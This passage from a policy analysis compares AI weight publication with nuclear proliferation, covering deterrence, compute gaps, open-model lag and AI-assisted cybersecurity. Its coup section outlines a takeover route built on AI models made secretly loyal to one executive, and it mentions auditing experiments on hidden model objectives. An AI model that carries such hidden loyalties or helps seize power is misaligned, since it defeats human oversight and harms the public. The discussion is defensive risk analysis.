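The earlier figure, that nuclear weapons make war 2.7 million times less likely, was implausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a pair of non-nuclear rivals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year. A nuclear pair would then fight once in 2.7 billion years. The dataset that Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) assembled for *No paradox here?* covers 1954 to 2010 and contains 566,221 yearly observations, but only 1,115 are of nuclear pairs, of which there are just 44. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no wars in 1,115 observations at the assumed rate.

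Standard regression methods can also fail when one group contains no wars. A larger protective effect always fits such data slightly better, so there is no finite best estimate, and the reported number may depend on where the software stops. A single war in that group removes this problem. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and the fighting passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher counts Kargil as a war.

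Bell and Miller's result doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect either, because it rests on so few cases. A real reduction in war could easily be too small, or the wars too few, for the statistics to detect it.

The evidence on pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons is also unsettled. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs, but not more war, apparently because states take on wider interests once they have the bomb. Suh (2023) reanalysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found that this result depended on pooling very different pairs of states. A more robust finding was that other states were less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute. Nuclear weapons may therefore protect the state that has them, but this doesn't establish that each new nuclear state makes the world safer.

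### Smaller wars and indirect ones

Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they might encourage smaller ones. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces a clear statement of the idea to 1956. During the Cold War, the idea led American strategists to fear that a stable nuclear balance would give the Soviet Union the confidence to invade Western Europe. Many of them wanted to make the balance less stable, which they called "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

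Bailo and Goldsmith doubted that pooled data could test the paradox, since comparing India and Pakistan with Tanzania and Turkey reveals little. They instead compared each of three nuclear rivalries with a weighted mix of other pairs of countries whose earlier conflicts had followed a similar pattern. India and Pakistan fought more after both had the bomb than this comparison predicted. China and India did not, nor did North Korea and the United States, although the North Korean data were limited.

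Rivals may also fight through others, for example by arming opposite sides in a civil war. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of such indirect conflict and found it significantly more likely between two nuclear states. A study that counts only direct clashes could therefore make nuclear rivals look more peaceful than they are. AI may offer similar ways to do harm without open war, such as helping a criminal group hack a rival.

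### What decades without nuclear war can prove

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the yearly chance of one had been 5%, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only 2%, so the risk was probably lower than that. But with a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of avoiding it would have been 46%. The record is therefore quite compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, which, if it continued, would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next 77 years.

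The record also doesn't show how much of the peace was due to deterrence and how much to other causes. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, says these other causes include memories of the Second World War and the superpowers' ability to get most of what they wanted without fighting. Because the number of nuclear states has stayed so small, the record is also no guide to what would happen with a hundred.

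### Whether deterrence carries over to AI weights

Nuclear deterrence depends on particular conditions. Some of them probably hold between major powers with frontier AI, but most fail when small or anonymous actors hold the weights.

Waltz thought few rulers would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because they couldn't be sure of staying hidden. The same fear should restrain a government considering a very large AI-assisted attack, since its rivals' intelligence agencies already watch it closely. That fear is much weaker for someone who works through hijacked computers or releases a pathogen that at first looks natural. Identifying the attacker also gets harder as more actors hold the weights. Suppose the evidence always fits the culprit and has a 5% chance of fitting any innocent holder. With nine holders, it fits 0.4 innocent ones on average. With a thousand, it fits about 50, and the victim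 might retaliate against the wrong holder.

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a first strike. Model weights are easy to protect against such a strike because a holder can keep copies in several places. The data centres needed to run them at scale are harder to hide, which is why states might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. But major powers such as the United States and China could answer a devastating AI-assisted attack with the weapons they already have, unless AI helped the attacker find their submarines or disable their command systems. Deterrence between them therefore doesn't require anyone to publish weights. A hospital with its own copy of a model may be able to defend itself better, but it still has no lawful way to punish an attacker.

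Nuclear weapons also keep their deterrent value when a rival builds better ones, because a country can retaliate without its warheads having to defeat the rival's. But AI models used for attack and defence compete directly, so a holder of last year's weights may lose much of its protection when a rival gets a better model.

**Something to lose.** Governments have cities and companies have assets, and both have leaders who want to keep their positions. A terrorist group may have no territory, and an attacker who expects to die may not care about punishment. In such cases, *L* in the formula above is close to zero, and even certain identification won't deter the attacker.

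The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, few enough for governments to study each rivalry and set up hotlines for a crisis. A thousand holders of frontier AI weights would form 499,500 pairs. The major powers could probably still watch one another, but they couldn't maintain mutual deterrence with every company or criminal group that had a copy.

**Verification.** Nuclear programmes leave physical traces. Sagan describes how North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste in a building that American intelligence recognised because its pattern of round and square holes closely matched Soviet designs. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, so governments can probably identify most of the states and companies able to do it, though perhaps not the models each has trained in secret. A copy of the weights is much easier to hide. Nobody can prove that a suspected holder has no copy,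 although a holder can prove that it has the model by using it.

**Model weights are easy to copy.** A state that gives away a warhead has one fewer, and the recipient can't turn it into a thousand. Someone who shares a model's weights still has them, and every recipient can share them too. The limit on copying warheads has no equivalent for weights, even between major powers, because a thief could copy a rival's best model without the rival noticing.

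Waltz's argument also relied on nuclear weapons being hard to build. He thought the least stable governments would rarely build them, because doing so takes trained teams and years of steady work. Downloading open weights takes neither, so publishing frontier weights would be much closer to the rapid spread he declined to recommend than to the slow spread he welcomed.

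## Whether a copy of the weights makes a holder a counterweight

A counterweight is a holder that can deter, resist or expose another's attempt to dominate, and these tasks take very different resources. A few skilled researchers with a modest number of chips might expose a hidden flaw in a rival's model. A holder resisting a rival that is using AI to break into a country's networks probably needs a model about as good as the rival's and enough computing power to run many copies of it. A holder can deter others only if it has some way to hurt them, such as an army or a court whose orders people obey. Of these resources, published weights provide only the model, as it was on the day of release.

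### Cheaper AI helps the leaders too

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe the trend with a simple function:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, *p* is the model's performance, and *f* improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance a given budget can buy (the *performance effect*), so the biggest spenders move ahead as well. They therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

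Suppose a developer has a hundredth of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, as in the estimate Kembery cited, the developer will take more than four and a half years to match the leader's current model. By then the leader will have better models and probably a larger budget.

Smaller developers can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little. But in a direct contest such as a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model may win most of what is at stake. A struggle for power is probably more like a lawsuit than like reading digits. Pilz and colleagues point out that even at a ceiling, the largest investors can run more copies of their models. They hope companies will use that advantage to defend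 people against attackers, but it would also help a company that wanted to dominate.

People who download published weights avoid the cost of training, but they still need chips to run the model.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. The gap in capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

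The measured lag of open models depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The lag also varies by subject, and in cybersecurity it seems to be longer than Raschka's figure.

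These comparisons use released models, but a developer's own staff can use a new model before its customers do. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 and released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but had still not released it the following April. If the leading developer's internal models are three months ahead of its public releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about six months behind the models its staff can use.

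Moonshot still looks like a serious rival. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The newsletter Interconnects had already described Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. Skill can evidently make up for some missing chips, which is encouraging for anyone who wants more independent developers. But downloading Moonshot's model doesn't give the holder Moonshot's skill.

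### Sixty-four chips against a million

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips because, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, larger groups of fast-linked chips run it more efficiently. Moonshot has not published a minimum, according to Northflank, another cloud company. The chipmaker AMD ran the model on eight of its MI355X chips, and a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on sixteen Nvidia chips. A university or a well-funded criminal group could therefore run a copy.

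Serving a model to many people is much harder. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Publishing the weights allowed other companies to run the model on their own machines.

If an organisation with 64 accelerators and a company with a million both run the same K3 weights, and every accelerator does the same amount of work, the company can do 15,625 times as much. It can finish a year of the smaller organisation's work in 34 minutes, or in a little over two days using only 1% of its chips.

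The difference is greatest when success is rare. Suppose each attempt at a research problem has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, and the smaller organisation's 64 accelerators can make 500 attempts a day. The organisation then has about a 5% chance of solving the problem on a given day. The company needs only one solution, and its 7.8 million daily attempts would produce about 780 on average.

Most real work doesn't divide this neatly. Copies of one model often fail in the same way, and some experiments take months however many copies are running. In Lohn and Jackson's model of people hunting for software flaws, ten times as much searching found only about four times as many flaws. If that pattern held over such a large range, the company would find about 335 times as many flaws as the smaller organisation, which is far less than 15,625 times but still a huge advantage for an attacker.

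The smaller organisation could use its 64 accelerators to check its own software, study a published model or sift through leaked documents. It could rent more, but then it would partly depend on the owner of the chips, who could cut it off. Pilz and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

A million accelerators may soon be a modest number. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. They calculate that this much computing power could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI that used as much computation as a human brain.

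### When a lag of a few months matters

Let *L* be a rival's lag behind the leader, *R* the time the rival needs to respond once it has the same capability, and *T* the time the leader needs to turn that capability into a lasting advantage. The rival can respond in time if

*L* + *R* < *T*

A rival that is three months behind and needs six months to respond has plenty of time if the leader must spend two years building factories for a new weapon, but not if the leader can disable the rival's defences within three months. A lag also matters less if the rival has another way to deter the leader, such as nuclear weapons that the leader's AI can't disable.

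AI that speeds up AI research could make the capability gap much larger and *T* much shorter. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates this research, better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. Three years is about the gap between GPT-2, which often lost its thread within a page, and ChatGPT. At nine times the usual pace, a leader with a 93-day head start would gain about 2.3 years of ordinary progress before its rival began to speed up. It could use the head start to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs.

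Davidson's figure is one researcher's forecast, and he thinks it more likely than not that progress will be slower. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead. The present lag can't settle this, because it arose while people still directed most AI research. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the laboratories would have to reach it within weeks of each other to prevent such a lead.

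### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Between 1950 and 2010 there were over 200 successful coups, but very few in mature democracies. A plotter normally needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by replacing those people. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Their scenarios need AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. One route combines several of the dangers they describe:

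1. An executive or a president gains sole use of the most capable AI, by restricting access on security grounds and replacing human researchers with AI.
2. This person has the AI build new models that are secretly loyal to them, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors.
3. The government and the army adopt the models, perhaps in a hurry because they fear a foreign rival.
4. On command, military AI seizes key buildings and disables any forces that might resist.
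5. The new rulers use AI to replace anyone who won't cooperate, and may extend their power abroad.

A plotter who already has a large lead could do without secret loyalties and instead hack the army's autonomous weapons, or have automated factories quietly build a private force of drones.

Getting sole use of the best AI is hard if other developers have comparable systems. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with one frontier project than with several. A rival abroad prevents a worldwide monopoly but is less useful for checking what happens at home. Congress, for example, is unlikely to ask a Chinese laboratory to inspect the Pentagon's software. The inspectors need to be in the same country or an allied one, with AI good enough to understand what they are inspecting.

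They also need more than the weights. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that had the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Thousands of people can study a published model, and some of them may find what official auditors miss, but an army is unlikely to publish the model that flies its drones.

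An army can protect itself by buying AI from several developers, so that no single executive controls all of its systems. This works only if the developers are independent of one another. If every supplier uses the same project's AI to write its software, the same hidden loyalty or flaw could end up in all of their systems. Adding a thousand more firms that run copies of that project's model would not protect the army from this.

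When someone attempts a coup, the people best placed to stop them are other armed forces inside the country. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups can win if larger forces don't intervene. A copy of the weights doesn't give a civilian the armed force to stop them. Wider access would help more against plotters who hack military systems, since the people who maintain those systems could use the same tools to find and fix vulnerabilities first, but they could do that through controlled access.

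Small holders may be most useful in shaping what people believe during a coup. Coups often succeed because everyone thinks they have already succeeded. If most officers rely on one AI adviser, whoever controls it could tell them all at the same time that resistance is pointless. A newspaper or regional government with its own model could check that claim and tell the officers what it found, if it could still reach them.

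Foreign states matter most after a coup. One with strong AI could stop the new rulers from dominating the rest of the world, though it might leave them in charge at home. Foreign rivals can also make a coup more likely, because an army that fears falling behind may deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whose orders the weapons should follow.

More developers also means more executives who might be tempted to stage a coup. The total risk of a coup falls only if having rivals lowers the risk from each developer enough to offset the larger number of developers. Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to expect rivals to lower it somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

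They would widely share AI that is good at strategy, give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and keep weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies. Most of this is controlled access, and a plotter who runs the company providing it could cut everyone else off. A legislature, court or allied government with its own copy of the weights, on its own chips, would still have a working model. This is a good reason to give copies to a few dozen trusted institutions, but it doesn't require public release.

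### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning is:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
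2. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to intervene early. They can start with spying and cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres.
3. They probably can intervene, because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and most laboratories have weak security.
4. A state that expects this will avoid the steps most likely to provoke an attack, above all letting AI design its own successors without human involvement.

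States would make the threat safer by discussing in advance what would provoke sabotage, escalating gradually and allowing inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja report several criticisms and answer them. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage loses it too, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth *V*, trying costs *C*, and sabotage works with probability *q*. Trying is worthwhile if

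(1 − *q*) × *V* > *C*

If sabotage works 90% of the time, the state should still try whenever success would be worth more than ten times the cost of the attempt. A government that thinks superintelligence would secure its power permanently could easily believe success is worth that much. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against such a government, which would have to spend heavily on protection, progress more slowly and reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but it means somebody may have to carry out the threat, possibly against a nuclear-armed state.

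David Abecassis objects that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that with inspections, states could agree on an earlier limit. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states see little of one another's projects and that sudden breakthroughs could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem. That is only a partial answer, because a state that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide and fortify its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortification that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but a state that did so would leave its most valuable project exposed to its enemies.

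The leader may also be the best at sabotage. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leading project could hack its rivals to wreck their training runs, or even to make their models secretly loyal to it. The weaker side can restrain the leader through sabotage only while its own attacks still work.

This kind of deterrence needs a handful of states with spies, cyber units and missiles. Those states don't need to hold one another's weights, and public release would make deterrence harder because bombing a data centre does not delete copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence between states with efforts to keep advanced chips and weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

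### Pauses, cartels and races

If AI becomes too dangerous, developers may need to pause together. Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of keeping to a pause for a year, the chance that all of them would keep to it would be 86% with three developers, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty.

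A long pause also has to cover more developers over time. If the computing power needed to train a given model kept halving every 8.4 months, after four years someone could train the model that caused the alarm with about a fiftieth of the original amount. The decline might slow if the pause also covered research into better algorithms, but such research would be harder to police than large data centres.

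Thousands of small holders matter less for a pause in training, since nobody can train a frontier model on 64 accelerators. But they could keep using and modifying anything developers had already published.

A small group of developers can agree to pause, or form a cartel, more easily than a large one. Three executives who trust and monitor one another might agree to hold back a dangerous model, or they might agree to keep the best models for themselves and say nothing about one another's abuses. The two agreements could look much the same from outside, which is a good reason to insist that any pause be public and open to inspectors.

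A government could also remove several counterweights at once by merging them. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a merger might reduce racing and improve security, but they would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary. If the United States merged its laboratories, the only other strong developers would be abroad, where they could do little to protect Americans from their own government.

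More rivals make collusion harder, but they can also make each developer less careful, as in the race models. Racing and the concentration of power can also reinforce each other. A counterweight abroad could help someone concentrate power at home, because a president who fears a Chinese lead has a ready excuse to merge the laboratories, shorten the audits and put AI in charge of weapons.

### A few strong rivals or thousands of weak holders

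Economists commonly measure how concentrated an industry is by squaring each firm's market share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result, called the effective number of firms, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. For three AI developers with a million accelerators each, the effective number is 3. If a thousand organisations with 64 accelerators each join them, it rises to only 3.13. If one more developer with a million accelerators joins instead, it rises to 4.

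This understates what small holders can do, because computing power is not the same as political power. A supreme court with no accelerators can restrain a company with a million of them, as long as the police obey the court. Universities, newspapers and city governments with their own models might discover an abuse sooner and help people organise against it. They would still rely on votes, strikes and court orders to stop it, and these work because governments need people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will remove that need. Small holders can therefore help much more before a plotter has replaced soldiers and officials with AI than afterwards.

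Strong rivals can do more to resist domination, but each could also cause a disaster while training a model, start a race or attempt a coup. So a second or third strong developer is easier to justify than a twentieth, as in the earlier formula for domination risk.

A weak holder's usefulness as a counterweight depends on its strength relative to the strongest actor, but the harm it can do depends on its model's absolute capabilities. A holder with sixty-four accelerators can do very little to counter an actor with a million, but might have enough to get help designing a pathogen. If open and closed models improve at the same pace, a small holder becomes more dangerous every year but no better able to restrain the leader.

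## What has happened in cybersecurity as access has spread

Cybersecurity offers the best chance to compare the formal models with real events, because people have used frontier models for both attack and defence there more than in any other field. In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a defender-first window, with open models several months behind. The results so far suggest that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but that defenders benefit only if somebody fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

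### Firefox before the public release

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. The organisations used the model under controlled access and did not receive its weights.

The clearest result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla was not a member of Glasswing, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026), but it already worked with Anthropic and had early access to the model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as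 low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026, including those it found in other ways.

Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary browsing could trigger, usually without checking whether a working attack is possible, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over someone's computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to get through them. Mozilla's engineers also saw the model repeatedly fail to get past one of these layers, because they had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing similar flaws one at a time.

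It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. But Mozilla had also greatly improved the software that directs its models, which lets them test suspected flaws and discard false alarms. Mozilla had already found serious flaws with models that anyone could use, and it advises other developers to start with those.

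Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts from this experience that defenders can "win, decisively". It argues that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can find them all once searching is cheap. This corresponds to the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when defenders have found almost everything an attacker could find. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an excellent human researcher couldn't have found, which is some evidence against an endless supply of flaws beyond human ability to find. However, Mozilla was still finding flaws in May, and it accepts that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

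In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla was well placed to do both because more than 100 people contributed code to the effort and Firefox can update itself on users' machines.

Mozilla did all this without holding the weights, so its success supports early access for capable defenders much more than it supports publication.

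### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

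Outsiders cannot check most of these results because partners often repair their own products quietly, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate effort to scan open-source software. Openwall (2026) preserved Anthropic's May count for that effort, and Anthropic (2026) has published a later one.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
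|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that projects patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The 12% figure makes the projects look slightly slower to patch than they are, since some of the reports were only days old. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the projects would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches and some of the May reports may have been duplicates.

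Much of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce a flaw before reporting it, unless a project asks for unchecked reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Once a flaw is reported, the project's maintainers have to write a patch. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

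Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

How much new holders would help depends partly on whether they can repair the flaws they find. A university that downloads a model and searches other people's software may only add to the maintainers' queue, as in Faghani's simulations of overloaded repair teams. A hospital supplier that searches and repairs its own product reduces the number of flaws that attackers can use. Either organisation might do just as well with controlled access to the model.

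The security company VulnCheck criticizes Anthropic's account of Glasswing in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. KIberblick thinks part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, but either number is small compared with 5,087 reports.

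VulnCheck also questions how many of the reports matter. The outside firms confirmed that 94% of the flaws they reviewed were real, but that figure includes flaws a maintainer may never bother to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

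VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, and attackers had used only two of those flaws. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but attackers would also have used few of these flaws if the patches came in time, or if older flaws were easier to exploit.

VulnCheck had warned that if Anthropic's findings waited too long, other people, who could include attackers, would find the same flaws first. It thinks a jump in duplicates from two to 1,670 bears this out. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported flaws duplicated Anthropic's own earlier findings, so the jump is poor evidence about how often independent searchers find the same flaws.

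Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. If he is right about the other models, keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected people less than Anthropic believes, because attackers could have used those models instead. Defenders without early access could have used them too, so they would also have lost less by not having Mythos Preview.

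### Six or seven months to prepare

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The lag on general tests is shorter, at three or four months. The cybersecurity lag, counted from 7 April, suggests that an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear in October or early November. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months.

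To benefit fully from the delay, defenders have to find each dangerous flaw, patch it and get users to install the patch before the delay ends. In Landolt and colleagues' game, this takes about 19 weeks on average with a model like Mythos Preview, and a six-month delay lasts about 26. A defender who starts promptly can therefore expect to finish with only about seven weeks to spare for a typical flaw. But many defenders have barely started. In early November, nobody had yet reviewed or reported roughly three-quarters of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software.

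Installing patches has become especially urgent. Landolt and colleagues report that attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack, and now need only hours. An organisation that waits a month to install a patch can therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

Defenders without early access can still use generally available models during this period. Anthropic says these models can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Nobody has published totals like Mozilla's or Anthropic's for defenders using open models, so it is hard to say how much protection those models provide.

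A company that spent the summer repairing the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found may also have to search again with each new frontier model. A fixed lag of six or seven months helps only if the company can finish the search and repairs within that time for every model.

### More attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), published on 24 November. The agency says attackers are combining widely available hacking software with either cheap open models or access that resellers sell illegally. This access is to closed models, whose developers never published the weights. The NCSC doesn't say how many attacks involved each, so we can't tell from its warning how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

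The agency also says that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that AI tools give them no new abilities but let them attack faster and more cheaply and persist for longer. It believes good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it has seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

Three weeks before the November warning, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations to prepare for an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, including more than a thousand in Linux in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploit. Both statements can be true if attackers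 have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses more often and have so far made little use of the newly discovered ones.

The timing suggests that worse attacks could follow. If open models are six or seven months behind closed ones, the models attackers could download in September were about as capable as the closed models of February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The autumn attacks are therefore weak evidence of what will happen once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview.

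Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. There may have been fewer attacks than reports, because one breach at a company that stores data for others may lead many of its customers to file reports.

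On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Such attacks are more worrying than the same number of attacks on online shops, because people depend on electricity and clean water. But a warning about targets doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or which models the attackers used.

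Investigators' growing awareness of AI-assisted attacks can also make a rise look larger than it is. If they recognised AI in 20% of these attacks in the spring and 60% in the autumn, the number they recorded would triple even if the actual number stayed the same. Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since Japan's regulator counts breaches whether or not anyone suspects AI. But nobody can yet separate the effect of awareness from a real increase in attacks.

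### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain how defenders as a group could have better tools than ever while most organisations become less safe. They distinguish "leading-edge" companies such as Google, which employ large security teams and expect skilled attackers, from the much larger group of "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

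Many of these organisations have escaped attack because there were too few skilled criminals to go round. Murphy and Stone describe the attacker's choice in economic terms, which a simple formula can express. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *V* and costs *C*, a criminal who wants money will attempt it when

*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a small manufacturer would pay $100,000 to recover its files, and an attack has a 5% chance of success. The attack would bring in $5,000 on average, so it would lose money if it took $20,000 of a skilled person's time. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, attacking the manufacturer becomes profitable, even though its defences are no worse than before.

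AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. Murphy and Stone conclude that, to be safe, slow organisations will have to patch faster than the best companies do today.

The total can therefore rise even while the best defenders improve. In an invented example, well-run companies make up a fifth of all organisations, and AI cuts their yearly chance of a serious break-in from 4% to 2%. If the chance for the other four-fifths rises from 2% to 6%, the average goes from 2.4% to 5.2%. The well-run companies start with a higher chance because they are more attractive targets. Mozilla's experience and the NCSC's warning could both be accurate in such a case.

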